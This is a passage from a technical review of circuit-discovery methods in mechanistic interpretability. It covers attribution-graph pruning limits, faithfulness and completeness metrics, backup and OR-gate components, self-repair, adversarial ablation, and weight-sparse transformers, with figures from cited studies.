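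*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits graphs to 7,500 features, since larger ones fit poorly in memory. It also traces back only from the most likely output tokens, using enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. It then applies the usual cuts of 80% and 98%. A graph took seconds to compute for the smallest Qwen-3 model in the study and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used graphs from Neuronpedia with a limit of 5,000 features.

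These limits matter little for short prompts. But at an average of 235 active features per token, as in Anthropic's largest Haiku dictionary, a prompt would reach 7,500 active features after about 32 tokens. Beyond that length, the 80% threshold applies to a graph that is already incomplete. The early estimates of influence can also be wrong because they omit paths through unexplored features. If a feature acts mainly through those paths, the search may never reach it.

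To handle long conversations, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a dictionary on the average of a model's activations over a whole turn. A turn then has about 128 active features however long it is, which makes the graph much smaller. These features can also capture properties of the turn as a whole. In one example, a reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active feature for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the researchers found no such feature with an ordinary dictionary.

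However, averaging loses information about individual tokens. The dictionary's squared error was 9.7% on turn averages but 180% on single tokens, which is worse than replacing every activation with zero. A graph built from these features might show that a model had detected a hostile request, but it couldn't show which word triggered the detection.

### Testing graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Researchers test whether the original model works the same way by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. *Circuit Tracing* calls this kind of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

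Anthropic's researchers tested the influence values that pruning relies on. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the original model and measured how much the output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. They also measured how much ablating one feature changed later ones. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence between the two features was 0.72, where 1 would mean that influence ranks the effects perfectly.

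This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep, but it is weaker evidence that the graph describes the mechanism correctly. A Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the effects, not their sizes, and the researchers also ignored their sign. In their feature interventions, they kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so the tests could not detect effects that work by changing attention. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights. It is harder for the graph to predict how the effect carries on through further features, and the single figure of 0.72 doesn't separate these indirect effects from the direct ones.

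A broader test compared the internal states of the two models after the same change, again with attention fixed. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of exactly 0.4, so these figures are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the change right and the direction somewhat wrong.

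The disagreement grows with each layer. The directions diverge gradually, but the sizes can become very different. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model treats the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants. The original model would rescale a vector that had grown too large, but with constant factors the vector can keep growing.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they had better completeness and replacement scores. Choosing a dictionary by its graph scores could therefore mean getting one that responds less like the original model.

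The interventions in Anthropic's case studies mostly had the effects the graphs predicted, but these were easier tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by large amounts, and tried several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. They then checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction.

Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. In one test, researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph had found a separate pathway for the final digit, but it wasn't precise enough to predict the model's answer when researchers suppressed features in that pathway.

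### Keeping 50 to 800 features

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) measured how well a model still did its task when they kept only a limited number of features. The graph scores do not measure this. They used public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. On an average prompt, 4,188 features are active in the Llama model and 5,190 in the Gemma model, counting a feature once for each token where it is active. The researchers kept between 50 and 800 of these for each prompt.

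Their method, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), adapts attribution patching to features that write to many layers. The score of feature f at token t is

score(f, t) = Σ (Δa · W(s)) · ∇(s)

where the sum runs over every layer s that the feature writes to. Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the original and corrupted prompts, W(s) is the vector it writes to layer s, and ∇(s) is the gradient of the task score there. The method keeps the features with the largest absolute scores.

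A feature can score low on its own and still matter in combination with another. A variant called FAP-Synergy looks for such features near the cut-off. For a borderline feature b and a feature c that is safely above the cut-off, it calculates

synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the task score the features recover. If b recovers 0.05 alone, c recovers 0.20 alone, and together they recover 0.35, the synergy is 0.10. FAP-Synergy tests each borderline feature with eight partners, takes the median and scales it. If the result is positive, it adds three times that value to the feature's normalised score. Negative synergy, which suggests that two features are redundant, doesn't lower the score.

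The table shows the results for indirect object identification (IOI), averaged over 2,000 prompts. Where there are two figures, the first is for FAP and the second for FAP-Synergy. The two methods have the same results at 200 features and above.

| Features kept | Llama, faithfulness | Llama, KL divergence | Gemma, faithfulness | Gemma, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 1.33 / 1.22 | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.82 |
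| 100 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 1.13 / 1.12 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

With 800 features, or 15% to 19% of those active, the models recover most of the behaviour. With 50 to 100 features, about as many as a person could study, they recover 27% to 40%. Faithfulness also varies widely between prompts. For Gemma with 800 features, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.52. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the prompts fall below 0.4 or above 1.4.

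On the second task, completing Python documentation, Chen and colleagues measured only KL divergence. As the number of features kept rose from 50 to 800, FAP-Synergy's divergence fell from 0.74 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.40 to 0.12 in Gemma. Keeping the 50 most active features in Gemma gave 0.43, so FAP-Synergy hardly helped at that size.

Relevance patching, adapted to features, was about as good as FAP by KL divergence, but its faithfulness was only 0.15 with 50 features on IOI in Llama. Patching each feature exactly did as well as FAP-Synergy with 50 features in Gemma, with a divergence of 0.81, but with 800 features the divergence was still 0.64. On an average prompt, only 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when patched alone, so the ranking of the rest was essentially random. Exact patching also took about 200 hours on one processor, compared with 24 for FAP at budgets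 up to 200.

FAP-Synergy helps only when the budget is very small. With 50 features, it lowers the divergence on IOI by 8% to 10%, about as much as adding 25 features chosen by ordinary FAP. With 100 features, the improvement is about 1%. Chen and colleagues chose the method's settings at 100 features, using a separate set of 500 prompts. The best of 30 combinations lowered the divergence on those prompts by 0.001 from a baseline of 1.14, which is too small a difference to be a strong basis for choosing settings.

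In one case, FAP-Synergy recovered a feature that responds to words beginning with J and works together with a later feature for first names. But at 50 features, both methods dropped a feature that is active on the "and" in "Arthur and Ruby" and links the two names. FAP-Synergy pairs borderline features only with ones already above the cut-off, so it can't find two low-ranked features that matter only together.

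Even with the correction, these results look much worse than the graph scores. Anthropic's 55-node graph has a completeness score of 0.70. Birardi and Paulo report the same score for a graph of 21 features that a person selected for Gemma 2 2B. With 50 features, the same model's faithfulness on IOI is at most 0.34. The prompts and dictionaries differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference in measures.

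Still, there are good reasons to expect a gap. The graph scores use the activations the kept features had when everything else was running. In Chen and colleagues' test, removing other features changes the inputs to those that remain, and the damage can build up from layer to layer. The completeness score also gives credit for partly explained steps. The replacement score, which requires an unbroken path, is only 0.30 for the 21-feature graph. That is close to the faithfulness with 50 features, but the tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

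### Using AI to read the graph

Chen and colleagues focus on budgets of 200 features or fewer because they think people struggle to understand circuits with 400 or more. If AI models can read the graph instead, researchers could keep 800 features and get the higher faithfulness shown in the last row of the table.

Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to describe each feature and GPT-5 mini to check the description, at about 2.35 cents per feature. At that rate, 800 features would cost only about $19, and all 524,288 in the Llama dictionary about $12,300.

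The quality of the descriptions is a greater concern. To measure clarity, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write new text from a feature's description, then checked how reliably that text activated the feature. For the documentation task in Llama, average clarity fell from 0.77 with 50 features to 0.64 with 100. The extra features are therefore harder to describe, and the researchers didn't test descriptions at larger budgets. People also misdescribe features. On addition prompts, Anthropic's researchers thought a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5, and they noticed the mistake only because they could check every possible sum.

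To turn a list of 800 descriptions into an explanation, someone also has to group the features and work out what each group does. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that no automatic method they had tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

The group that built circuits from Llama's neurons has since automated this step. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cluster neurons that respond to similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output. A language model then writes several descriptions of each cluster, another model predicts the cluster's behaviour from each description, and the pipeline keeps the one that gives the best predictions.

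On questions about state capitals, the AI descriptions predicted which words a cluster responds to about as well as human labels did, with a correlation between predicted and actual values of 0.77 for the descriptions and 0.78 for the labels. The descriptions were better at predicting a cluster's effects on the output, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. But the comparison favours the AI, because the pipeline selected its descriptions by the same measure, while the human labels were short names such as "Texas". People still choose the number of clusters. The pipeline also drops every neuron whose estimated effect is below 0.5% of the output score, so the AI descriptions are also based on a truncated circuit.

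Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules, using how each feature responds to four or five variations of the prompt. They tried this on a graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which an experienced person might need about two hours to read. Their method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. The completeness score was 0.83 and the replacement score 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the 21 features a person had selected.

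They also tested whether the groups controlled the model's answer. In prompts about the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas to try to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups for Texas and 38 with the human ones, so the 22-fold increase in features improved the graph scores much more than it improved control over the answer. The test was lenient, since they tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each state and counted a success if any worked, but random features never worked under the same rule.

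The method did less well in some other areas. It redirected the answer for 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but for only 42% of products and their founders and 19% of paintings and their painters.

As a control, Birardi and Paulo amplified the features with the highest influence, ignoring the groups. This redirected the answer for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though these features carried up to 2.9 times as much influence as the automatic groups. High influence therefore doesn't mean that a feature determines which capital the model names. Many of the most influential features may be needed for any question about capitals. A graph pruned by influence would keep those features and could lose the ones that distinguish Austin from Boston.

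An AI system can also use a graph without anyone reading it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) summarises pruned graphs with statistics, such as the number of features, the influence of error nodes and the shortest path from a token to the output, and uses these statistics to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. The graphs then don't need to be small enough for a person to read, but a warning from such a system doesn't tell a person what went wrong.

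AI makes it practical to include hundreds of features, instead of a few dozen, in explanations that people will read. People still see only a few labels, and have to trust that a label such as "Texas" fits all the features behind it. Even with 458 features, the replacement score is 0.53, so 47% of the influence on the output runs through ungrouped features or error nodes. A more capable AI could add more of the features, but the error nodes would remain unexplained until someone trained a better dictionary.

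## Why cuts remove backup, joint and suppressing components

Almost all the methods described so far score each component separately and discard those with the lowest scores. This works well when components contribute independently. But when one component can substitute for another, removing either alone changes nothing, so both can score zero. A circuit that lacks one of them may still reproduce the model's answers, so these cuts tend to reduce completeness more than faithfulness.

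### Three small cases

Suppose components A and B both feed a third component. In the table, 1 means an input carries its normal activation, and 0 means it carries the activation from a corrupted prompt. The last three columns give the third component's output when either input is enough (OR), when both are needed (AND), and when the inputs add up (ADDER).

| A | B | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
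| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising removes information by corrupting one input in the normal run, while denoising adds information by restoring one input in the corrupted run.

| Score for A | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction (noising minus denoising) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

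In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) used the AND and OR cases to show that noising and denoising each miss inputs that the other finds. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss OR inputs.

The damage depends on the search method. A top-k cut on noising scores drops both OR inputs, so the circuit loses both faithfulness and completeness. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so it drops A because B still works, then keeps B because it is now essential. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful, and adding A would use an edge without improving faithfulness. But the circuit is incomplete, for the same reason as in the earlier toy case of two identical sub-circuits.

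In real models, the interaction can be larger than the score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured it for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Restoring the name mover head L9H9 in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head did. Removing it from the normal run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it 12th. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising instead underrated early heads that help detect the repeated name, placing only one of nine in the top 26, while noising placed all nine there.

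When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interactions are small and the two rankings nearly agree. But this doesn't solve the problem, because both rankings then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26.

### Sorting real edges into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify edges by running the same search once with noising and once with denoising, keeping about the same number of edges each time. They label an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. To build a single circuit, they combine the two scores for each edge.

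The labels were checked on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. The table shows the remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers closely match the ideal truth tables, partly because of how the edges were sorted. Noising had already failed to detect the OR edges, so removing one of them was bound to change little. It is more informative that removing both eliminated the effect.

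The proportions depend heavily on the search method. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, ACDC found between 259 and 429 edges of each kind. With Edge Pruning, 605 were ADDER edges, and AND and OR edges made up about a fifth each. So these figures are weak evidence of how common each gate is in the model. The labels also depend on where the cut falls, since an ADDER edge that narrowly misses one of the two circuits gets the wrong label. Other relationships, such as a component that responds to exactly one of its two inputs, don't fit the scheme.

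Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured completeness by removing each circuit from the model and testing what was left. Lower accuracy in the remaining model means the circuit contained more of the mechanism. Each cell lists the figure for noising alone, then the figure for both directions combined, with the same number of edges.

| Method | 100 edges | 1,000 edges | 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 73% / 63% | 40% / 33% | 26% / 21% |
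| Edge attribution patching | 74% / 51% | 39% / 26% | 29% / 9% |
| Edge Pruning | 76% / 66% | 32% / 26% | 21% / 11% |

Attribution patching gains the most, as expected from the small cases, because it scores each edge with all the others active and so misses both inputs to an OR gate. Its combined circuit with 1,000 edges is more complete by this measure than its noising circuit with 5,000.

The removal test has a weakness that Mueller and colleagues identified, since removing one edge of an AND gate is enough to break the gate. But the combined circuits also did better on the stricter test by Wang and colleagues, which removes the same components from the circuit and the model. Over 30 random sets of two to five components, the average gap between circuit and model was 0.3 for the combined method and 1.2 to 1.6 for the others. Random sets make that test easier to pass, as the original IOI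 circuit showed.

Faithfulness changed much less. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and more faithful for attribution patching. Circuits from denoising alone were clearly less faithful because they lacked AND edges.

### Self-repair

A truth table treats each component's behaviour as fixed, but in a real model, later components can change their output after an ablation and make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit were an early example. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar response in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might otherwise have explained why models learn backups. *Explorations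 of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that self-repair occurred but was incomplete.

More recent measurements suggest that this compensation weakens as models grow, at least on one task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of the heads' direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the score ended slightly higher than before, and the heads would look useless if judged by the score alone. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the rest of the network restored only about 0.12 logits.

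Some of the repair comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. When less of that name's signal reaches these heads, they lower its logit less. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing their suppression can repair less in the largest model.

Other heads compensate by contributing more, including in the largest model. In one test, the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.85 logits of direct contribution, but its score fell by only 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, it fell by 0.88. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in this model, compared with one in the one-billion-parameter model. Cuts are more likely to remove a backup spread over so many heads, because each head's share is small.

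Redundancy can still be high in models of several billion parameters. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads that favour a remembered answer over what an image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 such heads changed some answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head did not change the answer. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair involves no change in behaviour at all. They describe a later component's effect on the answer as

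effect = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier component: 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0.6 and γ is −0.6, it contributes nothing in the normal run and 0.6 once the signal is gone. An ablation study would report that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

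On true-or-false questions in four models of seven to nine billion parameters, 68 of 81 later neurons and similar units had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers had chosen units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. This account doesn't make ranking safer, because the counterweight in the example would still score zero in the normal run.

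Repair can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Blocking either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The gradient for each position is therefore close to zero, even though the output depends on the pair. The paper's method flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which approximates blocking several positions at once.

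### Searching for a backup

Scores from the intact model can't always identify a backup, however accurate they are. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Their method, CoAx, therefore ablates a known part of the circuit, S, and measures each remaining component again:

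score(u) = effect of ablating u with S removed − effect of ablating u with S present

They tested it on the IOI circuit, with the three name mover heads as S. On their prompts, removing those heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. CoAx ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 58% for EAP-IG, where 50% is chance. When S was a different set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, CoAx's figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

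Adding the top eight heads to an incomplete circuit reduced the gap between how the circuit and the model respond to losing S from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The CoAx ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

When Punzo and colleagues deleted a whole circuit, they cut the paths from the input that a backup component might share. Removing only the three heads near the output leaves those paths intact, but a researcher must already know which part of the circuit to remove.

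### Features that something switched off

An attribution graph can also omit a feature whose inactivity is decisive. The graph includes only active features, so a feature that others have suppressed to zero has no node or edges.

*Circuit Tracing* gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 by default and −5 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total input is −2, so it stays off, and the model answers. The graph can show how the model reached its answer but not why it didn't decline to answer. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off.

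Anthropic's researchers found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair, then added the inactive ones to the graph by hand. This works only if researchers already suspect what the missing feature responds to and can write a prompt that activates it.

Graphs can show one feature suppressing another when both are active. *DifFRACT* reports negative edges that suppress a competing concept in an image generator. Changing the concept in the image required intervening on the suppressing features as well.

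### What a larger budget can restore

Keeping more edges restores small contributions that add up, because their scores are low but meaningful. It also restores active suppressing components if researchers rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. It restores other missing components slowly or not at all, because they either score near zero, like thousands of irrelevant components, or have no node to score.

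| What the cut removed | Search that can find it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One or both inputs to an OR gate | Noising and denoising combined | Up to twice the original search |
| Backups for a known part of the circuit | Ablate that part and score everything again | Two runs per candidate, repeated for each part |
| Backups for an unknown part | Test every combination | 2ᴺ runs for N components |
| Inactive features | Compare paired prompts | A second graph, plus a guess about what to compare |

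CoAx takes 284 runs per prompt to test the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Testing every edge the same way on 200 prompts would take about ten hours on one H100 at the rate measured earlier, and roughly four years for Llama 3.1 8B. Gradients could make this much faster. Gong and colleagues compared AtP* estimates before and after removing the name movers, and identified the backups almost as well as with exact ablation.

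Testing every combination is impossible even for heads alone, since 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. FAP-Synergy avoids this by testing only a few pairs, but larger groups can matter a lot. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, in small models trained on algorithmic tasks, ablating one group of components together did 14 times the damage predicted from testing each one individually.

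To find inactive features that active ones suppress, *Circuit Tracing* suggests ablating the active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones turn on. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would need 4,700 runs, which is practical. But if either of two features is enough to keep a third one off, ablating only one of them won't turn the third on, and testing all the pairs would take about 11 million runs.

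## Truncated circuits that score well and are still wrong

A circuit can leave out components that matter and still get a perfect faithfulness score, because the omitted contributions can cancel. Suppose the components inside a circuit add 3 to the score on a task, and two components outside it add 2 and −2. The full model scores 3. With both outside components ablated, the circuit also scores 3, so its faithfulness is 100%. Restoring only the component that adds 2 raises the score to 5 (167%), and restoring only the one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 1 (33%). The usual test misses both effects because it ablates the two components together.

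If a circuit omits n components, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of them to switch off, and the usual score covers only the case where all of them are off. A search that tries many circuits and keeps the highest-scoring one can select one whose omissions have effects that happen to cancel out. The score also depends on what replaces the omitted activations and on how researchers average over prompts.

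### How the test changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders measured the effect of these choices by retesting three published circuits, including the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had got their 87% figure by ablating the attention heads outside the circuit, which left every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those not in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the average was close to 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does.

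The score also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. On the real IOI prompts, few individual scores were near 100%, and some were above 10,000%.

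Another of the circuits, in Pythia 2.8B, names the sport that a famous athlete plays. It worked when the omitted edges carried average activations (mean ablation), but its accuracy fell to zero when they carried activations from a prompt about a different athlete. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because average activations leave three sports as possible answers, while activations from another prompt push the model towards a particular wrong one.

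Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to a way of isolating it. They use this to explain ACDC's poor results on the two compiled transformers. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits with zeros but searched with corrupted prompts. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted prompts both to define the circuits and to search for them, the search recovered the circuits perfectly.

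The choice of ablation can also reverse a conclusion about safety. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, refuse harmful requests. They used 265 pairs of prompts and kept 256 of the model's 364 nodes. When the omitted parts carried activations from a benign request, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap in refusal between harmful and benign requests, a score of 0.85. The score fell to −2.61 when they set the omitted parts to zero, which means the isolated circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with benign ones.

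The reversal rules out the claim that these nodes produce refusal by themselves, but it doesn't prove that the circuit lacks part of the refusal mechanism, because zeros are an unrealistic replacement. Many scoring schemes limit faithfulness to between 0 and 1, which would have turned −2.61 into 0 and hidden the reversal. The result comes from a single run.

Seth and colleagues also compared six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, and the table shows four of them. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the integration path to the model. Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. The last column shows how many of 15 attention heads from the hand-found circuit were among the method's top 15 nodes.

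| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

Contextual decomposition ranks last of the four methods with corrupted activations but first with zeros. It also found none of the known heads, since 12 of its top 15 nodes were MLP layers.

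A high faithfulness score may not predict how well a model performs when someone uses the circuit to decide what to remove. In Llama 3.2 3B, Seth and colleagues used ten ranking methods to choose which 30% of the model to remove, then measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The methods with higher faithfulness under corrupted activations tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result is for one model and one task, and the sign of the correlation changed on others.

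### Switching off other combinations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a stricter test. Its researchers split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, each a very simple matrix. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token, about 205 on average. To test the estimate, the researchers multiply each piece by

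mask = g + (1 − g) · r

where g is the piece's estimated importance and r is a number between 0 and 1 that the test sets. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can be off (r = 0), on (r = 1) or anything in between. The usual test sets every r to 0. Stochastic ablation draws each r at random, and adversarial ablation uses gradients to look for the values that do the most damage.

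In the opening example, stochastic ablation gives an average score of exactly 3, which looks perfect. Individual runs typically miss 3 by about 0.8, so the cancellation is visible only in the spread of scores. Adversarial ablation finds the score of 1 directly.

If we replace the two omitted components with 100 pairs, each with one component that adds 0.2 and one that adds −0.2, random values still miss by about 0.8. But an adversarial search can lower the score by 20 by switching off every positive contribution. Random tests can therefore overlook very harmful combinations, though the worst combination may be one that no prompt or edit would ever produce.

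The researchers pruned the pieces for the prompt "The princess lost her crown", keeping those that predict "her". The last three columns of the table give the probability of "her" under each kind of ablation. The full model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586.

| Ablation used while pruning | Pieces kept | All others off | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
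| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph is easy to read. One pathway carries the fact that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These are also the strongest pathways in the larger graph, so the short explanation is partly right. But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does, because it omits pathways that favour other words. Random ablation didn't expose the problem. Pruning with random ablation alone produced a 14-piece graph, and the probability still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

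A second example shows how the usual test can lead to a false claim about the mechanism. On the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing certain pieces of the attention output in layer 1, the second layer, cuts this to 0.015, so the full model clearly relies on them. In the pruned graph with everything else off, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at about 1. A researcher who tested only the isolated graph would conclude that the model doesn't need them. If the researcher adversarially ablates the other pieces instead of turning them off, removing the same pieces cuts the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

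The 150-piece graph passed only a four-step adversarial search. For the whole set of pieces, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Whether an explanation passes therefore depends on how long the researchers search.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues against demanding complete robustness, since a strong enough search can add up tiny, irrelevant contributions until they change the answer. In one test, the researchers limited the search to a single setting for a whole batch of text, so that it couldn't rely on quirks of one prompt. They suggest requiring robustness to ablations that people might realistically perform, but they don't have a rule for when to stop.

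### Whether earlier circuits share the fault

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also states a belief that the same fault probably affects any method that finds circuits with masks but without adversarial ablation, which would include those used in much of the earlier literature. But the paper tests only its own graphs.

Some earlier results are consistent with this. The IOI circuits with a faithfulness of 3.20 in Gemma-2 2B outperformed the model by far more than the graph for "her" did. Masks can even extract good performance on image tasks from networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism. But a circuit can also outperform its model by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely.

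The risk also varies between methods. Attribution patching scores edges one at a time, so it is unlikely to select omissions whose effects cancel. Gradient descent on a mask adjusts all the edges together and can find such combinations, and it is least constrained when the training loss rewards only the right answer. Edge Pruning's usual loss, the KL divergence, penalises a circuit for outperforming the model, but it would not penalise omissions whose effects cancel exactly.

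*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran Edge Pruning on IOI with both kinds of loss. After training for the right answer, the two least similar circuits from different runs shared 6% of their combined edges. With the KL divergence, the least similar pair shared 34%. This supports the view that training on the answer alone leaves more room for arbitrary circuits, but low overlap isn't direct evidence of cancellation. The claim about earlier work is therefore plausible for work that trained masks on a task and weaker for the rest. Settling it would take an adversarial search on published circuits, such as those for CodeLlama.

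### Models trained to have small circuits

Another response is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

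For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both necessary and sufficient by the usual tests.

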